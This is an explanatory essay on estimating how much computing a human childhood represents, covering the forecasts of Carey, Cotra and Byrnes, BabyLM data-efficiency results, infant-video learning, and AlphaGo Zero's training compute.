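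Faster processors alone will not fix this. In the data that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, memory per dollar grew tenfold in about five years, but memory access time took almost nineteen years to fall by the same factor. In 2008 they expected processing to be a more serious obstacle than storage, but warned that memory access was falling behind. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s excludes such delays. A program that used 1 per cent of its computer's rated speed, as CerebroSim did, would need a computer rated at 10^17 FLOP/s to do the same work.

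## How much computing does a human childhood amount to?

Eighteen years of 365 days contain 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying that by an estimate of the brain's computing speed in FLOP/s gives the human-childhood milestone. The result ranges from about 10^22 to more than 10^33 FLOP, almost entirely because the brain estimates differ.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Eighteen years (FLOP) | Eighteen years (petaflop/s-days) |
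|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Carey converts it | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 200 |
| Carlsmith, for matching a brain | 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 6,600 |
| 10^11 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 790,000 |
| Median of AI Impacts' collection | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 7 million |
| Simulation that includes metabolism | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | 7 × 10^13 |

Carey published the petaflop/s-day totals for Moravec's estimate, the median and the simulation with metabolism. The other two rows apply the same multiplication to Carlsmith's figure and the corrected figure for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Carey's footnotes give the products in FLOP/s-days, so the median appears there as 6.57 × 10^21. Reading that number as FLOP would understate the median by a factor of 86,400.

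Recent work often starts from 10^15 FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for the human mind, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts it into about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Over 18 years, that comes to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the table apart from rounding.

The length of childhood affects the total much less than the estimate of the brain's computing power does. Using Cotra's 32 years would less than double Carey's total. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), thought 30 years was far too long, because the cleverest fifteen-year-olds program better than most adults. Stopping at fifteen would reduce Carey's total by only a sixth.

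A computer could also do a childhood's worth of calculation in much less than eighteen years. Byrnes noted that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took 14 days to train on about 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the computer would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second. This assumes that developers could divide the work among as many chips as AlphaStar used. AI Impacts' figures for communication within the brain suggested that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes expected to do much better, because most of the brain's connections are short and would stay inside a single chip, but he said he was no expert on this.

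### What fails without each of Carey's conditions

Carey claimed that a childhood's worth of compute would be enough only for an AI with a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. The compute also has to be enough to simulate the brain in as much detail as its intellectual performance requires. With less, the system would have to be smaller than a brain or learn for less time, and the human example would no longer show that it could succeed.

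An AI with a less efficient learning algorithm than the brain's would need more computing. If it did as much computing per second of experience as a brain, but needed a hundred times as much experience to learn the same things, it would need a hundred childhoods' worth of computing, or 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at Carlsmith's rate. If it also needed ten times as much computing per second of experience, the total would be 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

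A system without the built-in knowledge starts behind a newborn baby, though the difference may not show at first. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), researchers used simulated evolution to shape neural networks before any ordinary training. The evolved networks showed no advantage in baseline performance, but they learned about ten times as fast. If babies gained as much from evolution, a system that started from nothing would need about ten childhoods to catch up. The experiment can't show that they did, because it measured only artificial networks.

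The data condition is different because extra compute may not make up for a lack of suitable experience. Even a perfect copy of a child's brain would not learn to talk if it saw only StarCraft. Byrnes considered a harder case, in which a system could learn only by controlling a robot that handled objects and talked with people for tens of thousands of hours. Faster chips would help little, because the robot would still have to spend those hours acting in the real world. He thought this case highly unlikely and expected videos, books and virtual environments to provide most of the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end.

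### Cotra's lifetime anchor and the factor of 1,000

Cotra started with a figure of 10^24 FLOP for the 32 years an infant takes to reach peak productivity, which was only ten times the computing used to train AlphaStar. Supposing that this was the right biological comparison, Cotra gave four reasons to think a developer would need a good deal more in practice.

One was that AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person would need about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read that much. Cotra estimated that AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience and that OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, had 200. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra did not expect a more capable one to need much less data.

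Model size was another reason. A larger model does more computing for each second of experience, and it also needs more experience because it has more adjustable numbers to set. In Cotra's calculations, making a model ten times larger raised the total computing needed for training about a hundredfold. For several of the other anchors, Cotra had already assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computing speed.

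Cotra also used a brief comparison by Christiano between human technologies and their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost, but only 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they used once built. Cotra thought that a lifetime's computing was more like manufacturing cost, and that the brain's speed in FLOP/s was more like energy use.

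The last reason was that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and the way objects move. Engineers might be able to give a model the same start, but finding out how may take trial and error. Without that start, the model may need extra training to catch up.

These reasons don't determine a particular number, so Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median of about 1,000 times the anchor, or 10^27 FLOP, with a long tail of higher requirements. As a rough check, a model that used ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain and needed GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of experience would also take 10^27 FLOP to train. With AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes it would take 10^29, so the factor could easily have been larger.

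Byrnes argued that the comparison with nature counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations, and chips use much more energy to perform those operations than the brain uses to do its own work. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human technology is usually worse than nature. *GATE* makes a similar adjustment to the computing needed to run an AI, raising the yearly figure from 3 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP because the brain is so efficient, and the same objection applies.

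Byrnes thought the right factor was probably well below 1, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, without imitating neurons. His example was a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer could replace with one line of code for a sine wave.

The point about double counting is good, but it doesn't affect Cotra's evidence about data. The figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 measures how much experience the model needed, which Carlsmith's estimate doesn't account for. Byrnes replied that an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as much data as the brain does. This follows if, as he assumed, human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks and researchers will eventually discover it. He made these assumptions for the sake of argument and did not fully believe them. Cotra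 assumed the algorithms of 2020 in her forecast, so she and Byrnes were largely answering different questions.

### Why had nobody done it already?

Cotra's distribution still gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used or could easily afford. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative system had cost only $30 million to $1 billion, some company would probably have paid for one, since the rewards would have been enormous. A low requirement would also have meant that investors had badly mispriced AI companies, and that the value AI adds to the economy each year could rise from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time.

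To allow for this, Cotra cut the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, made steadily smaller cuts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and made none above that. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability, all from below the old median. Cotra then scaled the rest back up to 100 per cent, which moved the median to the old 65th percentile, at about 10^28 FLOP.

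Byrnes replied that companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The fact that no company had built a transformative system for a few million dollars was decent evidence that the methods of 2020 would not produce one at that price, but weak evidence about what a better algorithm could do with the same compute. On Byrnes's assumptions, training might cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm and had spent up to ten years turning it into an industrial tool. He called this plausible, meaning that he gave it a probability of more than about 25 per cent.

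Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could turn out right. A model might need only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP for each second of experience, at most a thousandth of the brain's speed, and learn from tasks that gave it feedback within seconds. Or a very large model might learn from far less data than machine-learning trends implied. Cotra thought both unlikely, and the anchor, with a weight of 5 per cent, had little influence on the forecast. In a 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found that the forecast date barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network learning tasks that last hours or days.

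### Had evolution already done the design work?

A child starts with what evolution has built into the brain, whereas a neural network usually starts with random numbers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), using the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He called pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, "crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute for what animals inherit. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed pre-training somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He pointed out that models see trillions of tokens, while no person sees trillions of words.

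If they are right, pre-training has to provide some of what evolution gave the child. But "somewhere between" is too vague to be a very useful estimate. Cotra's unadjusted totals for a lifetime and for evolution differ by a factor of 10^17, so a requirement between them could be anything from easy to meet to hopelessly large.

It is also unclear what should count as the model's childhood. Amodei said that a trained model learns very well from material a user gives it, and likened this to something between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel asked why, then, companies were building so many practice environments to teach models particular programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that the aim was to give a model enough variety to generalize, as broad pre-training had done earlier. If pre-training partly plays the role of evolution and some learning comes later, no single stage corresponds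 to a childhood.

Patel had raised a different objection with Karpathy, arguing that the genome is far too small to describe the brain's connections, so evolution must have supplied a way of learning and left most of the knowledge to be learned. Patel put human DNA at three gigabytes, while Cotra's figure is 750 megabytes, at two bits for each of the genome's letters. Even one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes, more than 10,000 times Cotra's figure. Karpathy agreed that the genome must greatly compress the brain's design and that it encodes some learning algorithms. He added that pre-training gives a model both knowledge and the ability to learn, and that the knowledge may hinder the model.

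A small genome limits how much a baby can inherit, but it doesn't show that finding that inheritance took little computing. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi and Khajehabdollahi, 2026) describes the genome as a compressed store of useful biases, which development expands into working networks that experience then refines. Evolution may have had to try an enormous number of genomes to find those biases.

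Carey answered that human designers will probably supply most of the algorithm, and that their thinking uses hardly any compute compared with simulating evolution. But designers have to test their ideas. If they needed a hundred full-length attempts to find a design that worked, they would use a hundred childhoods of compute. Byrnes expected one or two full-length runs to be enough, along with many small experiments. He believed OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller tests.

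The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), defended the childhood milestone by comparing it with the history of flight. Birds, like brains, are the product of a vast evolutionary search, and in 1900 engineers did not understand how they soared or steered. Yet people built aeroplanes at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Kokotajlo suggested that model size and training time may play the same part in AI as engine power did in flight, allowing engineers to use cruder designs as both increase.

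He also argued that the brain would look intricate and efficient even if a simple design could do its job. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would make a young animal much more likely to die before adulthood. Evolution would therefore tend to favour clever shortcuts that an engineer might not need. Some of what babies inherit may also make them want things that help them survive and reproduce, without making them more capable. If a simple network ten times the brain's size, trained for ten times as long, could do the job, training it would take about 100 lifetimes of compute, or 10^26 FLOP on Cotra's figures.

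Kokotajlo called the case of flight weak evidence and wanted a wider study of inventions that have a model in nature. He thought critics needed to name something the brain has that AI needs and won't acquire soon, and that the ability to learn from little data was a good candidate. The argument is that an AI that runs a company can't afford thousands of expensive mistakes, and that larger networks were becoming more data-efficient too slowly to match people through size alone. He thought this argument was good but was not persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have said much the same about steering an aeroplane.

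### Is the brain an efficient learner?

The human brain might also be a poor standard because it learns inefficiently. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and argues that better methods could learn as much with far less computing. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them very little. The brain also works within biological constraints, and evolution found its design by blind search. Forethought cites an estimate that removing these handicaps could improve efficiency by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, though it presents the whole calculation as rough.

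Machine-learning researchers have measured which balance between network size and amount of training data gives the best results for a fixed amount of compute. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if the same rule applied to brains, the ideal amount of experience for a human brain would be about 10,000 times what a person gets in a lifetime. No animal can live that long, so a large brain that learns quickly may be the best that evolution could do. An engineer with plenty of data could train a smaller network for longer and might need less compute to reach the same ability. But the rule comes from artificial networks, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains.

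Forethought's possible savings are compatible with Cotra's thousandfold increase, because Cotra was judging the learning algorithms of 2020 and Forethought was asking how good they could eventually become. Developers could need 10^28 FLOP with one generation of algorithms and less than 10^24 with a much later one, even though a child's brain does the same amount of computing in both cases.

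## How much more experience do AI systems need than a child?

The childhood milestone assumes that a machine can learn as much from eighteen years of experience as a child does. Language models need far more experience, and train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a child hears. When researchers limit them to the number of words a child hears, the models learn a good deal of grammar but not much of what children do with language. Some vision models do better and learn to judge depth and motion from a few months of video. A system that needs more experience doesn't always need more compute, though, because it may do much less computing on each word than a brain does.

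### How many words does a child hear?

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so researchers extrapolate from samples. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month. A teenager who reads two or three books a week takes in roughly another 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Language input |
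|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower estimate | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old, upper estimate | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old, lower estimate, no reading | 30 million words |
| Twenty-year-old, upper estimate, keen reader | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model (2022) | about 1 trillion tokens |
| Typical large models in 2026 | trillions of words |

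The figure for 2026 comes from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A model trained on 10 trillion words would have had about 170,000 times as many as a five-year-old, using the upper estimate of the child's words, and 1.7 million times as many using the lower. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, he put it at three or four at least, and sometimes six. The gap grew because developers were using more text, while children were hearing no less than before.

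### Two ways to measure GPT-3's reading

Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 assumes a person who reads about three tokens a second for 32 years. A comparison with the words children hear gives a much larger ratio. A child at Frank's upper estimate hears 100 million words in a little over eight years, and GPT-3's training text was 3,000 times as long. (Counted in words rather than tokens, the ratio would be somewhat lower.)

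The two ratios differ by a factor of 30. Cotra's imaginary reader reads without a break, whereas the child's million words a month come to only 0.4 words a second, averaged over day and night. This difference in rate accounts for a factor of about eight. The rest arises because the reader continues for 32 years, while the child reaches 100 million words in about a quarter of that time.

The 100 lifetimes are how long a person would take to get through the same text. The figure of 3,000 is better for comparing how efficiently people and models learn language, because it is based on the amount of language people actually learn from. But it leaves out everything else a child sees and does.

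### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants in its main track may use up to 100 million words, and those in a smaller track up to 10 million. The organizers supply transcribed speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can substitute their own text. Since 2025, entrants have also had to stop training after about ten passes through their text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that children don't hear the same input hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computers.

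The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual adults score about 90 per cent, and pooling their answers gives 96 per cent. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, was the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues compared. It scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

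The 2025 competition brought little overall progress. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the main track's winner averaged 58.4 on language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT, which they had retrained as a baseline, scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the baselines by one point. Some models trained on 100 million words or less did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but they still fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

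Scores from 2026 show the same uneven pattern. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a model that ranked sixth of 55 in the main track at the time of writing.

| Test | Task | Score from guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Brasoveanu and colleagues' best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
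| EWoK | Prefer the sentence that fits basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| COMPS | Prefer the correct property of a thing | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Entity tracking | Say what is in a box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |

The EWoK score was the highest in the track but less than ten points above guessing. On entity tracking, which offers five possible answers, the model did hardly better than chance. Grammar scores in other languages were similar to those in English, though each language has its own test. In May 2026, the best grammar scores in the competition's new multilingual track were 80.8 per cent for English, 81.7 for Dutch and 78.6 for Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

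BLiMP probably overstates the models' grammatical ability, because most of the constructions it tests are common in ordinary text. Linguists who study how children learn grammar are more interested in rules that children follow after hearing very few examples. On a test of such rules, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, and it was barely above chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

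BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found this when they tried to use prompts in place of some of the tests that require extra training. They cite earlier work suggesting that the necessary mechanism appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank noted that even children who hear relatively little speech can learn the rules of a new board game. A study in the 2025 findings also tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

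### Learning through an infant's eyes

Text leaves out most of a child's experience, so some researchers train models on video from cameras that infants wear on their heads. One collection, SAYCam, covers three children from about 6 to 32 months old. In 2024 Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from one of the children to train a model that matched video frames with the words spoken at the time. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the model learned to connect words with objects and could apply them to new examples. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025) extended the work to all three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech.

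Later attempts to teach models language from such video were less successful. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours from BabyView, a larger collection of infants' recordings. Both kinds performed near chance when tested with pictures on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. When trained on a similar number of captioned photographs instead, both came close to the performance of CLIP, a model trained on images and text from across the web.

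Captions describe their pictures, but parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing how well sentences fitted their own images with how well they fitted random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the infants' recordings 0.01. Some other researchers make the task easier than a child's by selecting the most useful moments. For the training set in *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), for example, a program removed clips in which the speech and picture seemed unrelated, leaving 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours.

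Models that learn only to see have done much better. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in the rest of a video frame, given a tenth of it and one whole frame from a fraction of a second earlier. To do this well, the network has to learn how things move. It trained on 868 hours of video, about three months of a child's waking life.

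Without further training, the network was over 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points in a scene was farther away, better than older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. It got nearly everything right in most categories of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves its support. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

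Aw and colleagues compared the network with other AI systems rather than with people, because few tests allow a direct comparison. They also didn't test whether it remembers that hidden objects still exist. But for some basic visual skills, current methods seem to need no more experience than a young child gets.

### Why do children need so little?

Frank's first explanation is the head start that evolution gives babies. If that is the reason, models might learn faster with more suitable built-in structure. Brasoveanu and colleagues tried this with a network that partly separates the relations between words from the words themselves. After training on 10 million words, their best version scored 70.7 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 68.2 for the best standard network. The largest gains were in sentence structure. The overall improvement is small compared with the gap between models and children.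 The BabyLM results also don't show that children must have inborn rules of grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude only that current models haven't proved that children can learn grammar without them.

Another explanation is that children learn words together with sights, sounds and touch, which help them work out what the words mean. So far, adding pictures hasn't helped BabyLM models much. No entry in the competition's image-and-text track beat the organizers' baselines, and the organizers have since merged that track into the main ones. These results are weak evidence against the explanation, because captioned photographs are a poor imitation of a child's surroundings and few teams took part.

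Children can also seek out the experience they need by picking things up, choosing where to look and asking questions. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a theory by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues in which this active learning and social cues are central. A model trained on head-camera video learns from the results of a child's choices but can't make any of its own. The poor performance of such models therefore doesn't show that a machine would fail if it could explore.

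Adults may help by speaking simply and responding to what the child says. BabyLM's organizers tested a version of such responses in a track where a larger model could correct or score a smaller one's writing, but no entry in it outperformed the models in the main track. Simple speech alone doesn't seem to help models consistently either. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the text was transcribed conversation with children or Wikipedia. The evidence from children is mixed too. Studies of English learners suggest that speech addressed to the child matters much more than overheard speech, but the children of the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them.

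Some of the gap may also come from differences in testing. Frank pointed out that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks and plenty of help. He still expected a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults have read far less than language models and can pass most of the tests the models are given.

### Do children really get less data?

Another reply is that children seem to need little data only because the comparison counts words and leaves out what they see. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, which is a rough assumption, the two eyes deliver about 2 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has taken in around 10^14 bytes. A large language model trained on ten trillion words, at six bytes a word, has had 6 × 10^13 bytes. By this measure the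 child has had more data than the model, and about 100 times as much as GPT-3.

The calculation is useful because it shows why 100 million words shouldn't be treated as the whole of a childhood. But there is usually much less to learn from a byte of visual input than from a byte of text, since most of what we see barely changes from one moment to the next. Text also contains far more facts and reasoning for its size, because people write it to tell each other things. Children born blind learn to talk, so sight can't be essential to learning language. The argument is more convincing for skills such as judging depth and motion, which Aw and colleagues' network learned from video alone.

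### From extra experience to extra compute

To turn an experience ratio into a multiplier for the childhood milestone, one also has to compare how much computing the system and the brain do on each unit of experience:

compute multiplier = experience ratio × ratio of compute per unit of experience

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Running it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about three times that, or about 10^12 FLOP per token. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At a reading speed of three tokens a second, this is 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second of reading, about one three-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. So although GPT-3 had 100 lifetimes of reading, its training took only about a third of the 10^24 FLOP in Cotra's lifetime anchor.

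The larger ratio of 3,000 leads to the same total if compute is also compared per word. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP for every word a child hears at Frank's upper estimate, roughly 2,600 times what GPT-3 used per token. The two factors almost cancel, so GPT-3's training took about as much compute as a brain does in the eight years in which a child hears 100 million words.

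BabyLM models are at the other extreme. The 2026 GPT-2 baseline for the main track has 98 million parameters and sees up to a billion words, counting repeats. Its training takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in ten minutes. The model has a child's supply of words but only about a millionth of a childhood's compute. We therefore can't tell from its failures what the same words could teach a system that did as much computing as a child.

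More compute can partly make up for less data because a network rarely learns everything it could from an example in one pass. Developers can repeat the example, use a larger network or run more steps of calculation on each word. If they have plenty of text, they can instead train a smaller network on more of it, giving the network more chances to learn the same pattern from new examples. Companies have had trillions of words cheaply available, so they have had less reason to get as much as possible from each one.

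BabyLM is a good place to study this trade because, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, its main tracks limit words but not FLOP. In the 2024 competition, entries that used more compute tended to score higher, largely because they made more passes through the text. In 2025, when the organizers limited the number of passes, the link between compute and score was weak in the main tracks. Extra computing can also partly make up for a smaller network. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model that uses the same layers repeatedly. With 12 million parameters, it scored 71.2 per cent on BLiMP, almost the same as an ordinary GPT-BERT with 31 million.

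More computing can't fully make up for having less text. Rereading can't supply a fact that the text doesn't contain. A very large network may also memorize a small collection of text instead of learning rules that apply elsewhere, so developers can't simply scale up a BabyLM model until it uses a childhood's compute. They would need a training method that keeps improving the model on the same 100 million words while doing about a million times as much calculation.

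## What do game-playing systems that learn from scratch add to the estimate?

Language models learn from a limited supply of human-written text, but a program that learns a board game can produce its own training data by playing against itself for as long as its developers can pay for the computing. Carey used the best-known example, AlphaGo Zero, as a rough guide to how slowly machines learn. At one game an hour, the games it needed to become superhuman would take a person 285 years, almost 16 times the length of a childhood. Other game-playing systems have needed from two hours to thousands of years of play, so the factor of 16 does not apply to machine learning in general.

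### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned first from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a program that looks ahead.

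The network takes a board position and its recent history and produces a probability for each possible next move. It also produces a value, which estimates who will win, from −1 for defeat to +1 for victory. Its parameters were random at the start of training, so both outputs were useless then.

Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation began at the current position and followed a line of play until it reached a position that the search had not yet examined. At every step, it took the move with the highest score:

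score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. The search tries a move early if the network rates it highly. Each trial shrinks the second term, so the search soon drops the move unless it leads to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages for all the moves along the way.

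The search usually found better moves than the network had proposed, and the network could learn from the difference. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search likes what follows and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The program then trains the network to give that move 75 per cent. It also trains the network to predict who won the game. One measure of error covers both aims:

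error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large parameters

The result of the game is z, either +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the network's probability. The error is smallest when v matches z and p matches π.

The best network to date played 25,000 games at a time, while the training program adjusted a new network using positions from the latest 500,000 games. The new network then played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent of them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that each round improved the program slightly, so the next round had better games to learn from.

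Silver and colleagues ran this training twice. The short run produced 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and at the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The long run used a network with twice as many layers and produced 29 million games in forty days. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

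Much of this strength came from searching ahead during play. Without the search, the network from the long run had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With the search, its rating was 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four, so even after 29 million games the network alone was far weaker than the complete program.

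AlphaGo Zero also started with some knowledge. It had the exact rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves without error, and its network was laid out to fit the grid. Its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Silver and colleagues tuned the search with a network from a preliminary run, so the published totals leave out some of the games used to develop the method.

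AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. But it learned ladders, a kind of capture that can run across the whole board, only much later, although they are among the first things people learn. A teacher can explain a ladder to a person in a few minutes, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn about them without instruction.

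### From 2.5 million games to 300 years

Carey took the figure of 2.5 million games from a model by the Median Group, a research organization. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after roughly that many games, halfway through the short run. At an hour each, the games would last 9 × 10^9 seconds, or 285 years, which Carey rounds to 300. The AlphaGo Zero-games milestone is that time multiplied by an estimate of the brain's computing power.

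| Stage of training | Games | Years at one game an hour | Total at 10^15 FLOP/s | Total at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes AlphaGo Lee | 2.5 million | 285 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^27 |
| End of the short run | 4.9 million | 560 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| End of the long run | 29 million | 3,300 | 10^26 | 10^29 |

Carey used only the first of these stages, with the brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s. The lower estimate is Carlsmith's figure for matching a brain. Training runs were growing so fast in 2018 that Carey expected them to get from the childhood milestone to this one in only 14 months.

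The hour per game is a guess at a human pace. Each side had two hours in the match against AlphaGo Lee, and at four hours a game, 2.5 million games would take 1,140 years. At ten minutes a game, they would take 48 years. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move of these games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) uses 211 moves for a typical game, which would take less than a minute and a half at that speed. The 2.5 million games would then add up to about seven years of play, which DeepMind fitted into 36 hours by running many games at once.

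Comparing AlphaGo Zero with one person also makes it look slower than it was. As Silver and colleagues point out, people built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games, and condensed it into proverbs and books. A student inherits this knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover much of it. The program no longer seems slow if we compare its 285 years with the time humanity needed to develop the game, rather than the time one student needs to learn it.

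### How much compute AlphaGo Zero really used

Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's actual training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It is not obvious which of the two runs this figure describes, because OpenAI's survey of training compute shows worked calculations for many systems but not for AlphaGo Zero. Counting how often the program used its network gives a fairly clear answer.

Nearly all the computing went into the search. In the short run, 4.9 million games of 211 moves, with 1,600 simulations for each move, required about 1.7 × 10^12 evaluations of a board position. Each evaluation took roughly 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP, estimated from the size of the network's layers, so the run took about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 330 petaflop/s-days. Adjusting the network's parameters added less than 1 per cent.

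The long run had six times as many games as the short run and a network twice as deep, so it took about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,900 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's published figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days is about half of this and almost six times the estimate for the short run. Since OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, its figure most likely describes the long run. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* also counts AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master among the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP, and the short run used less than that.

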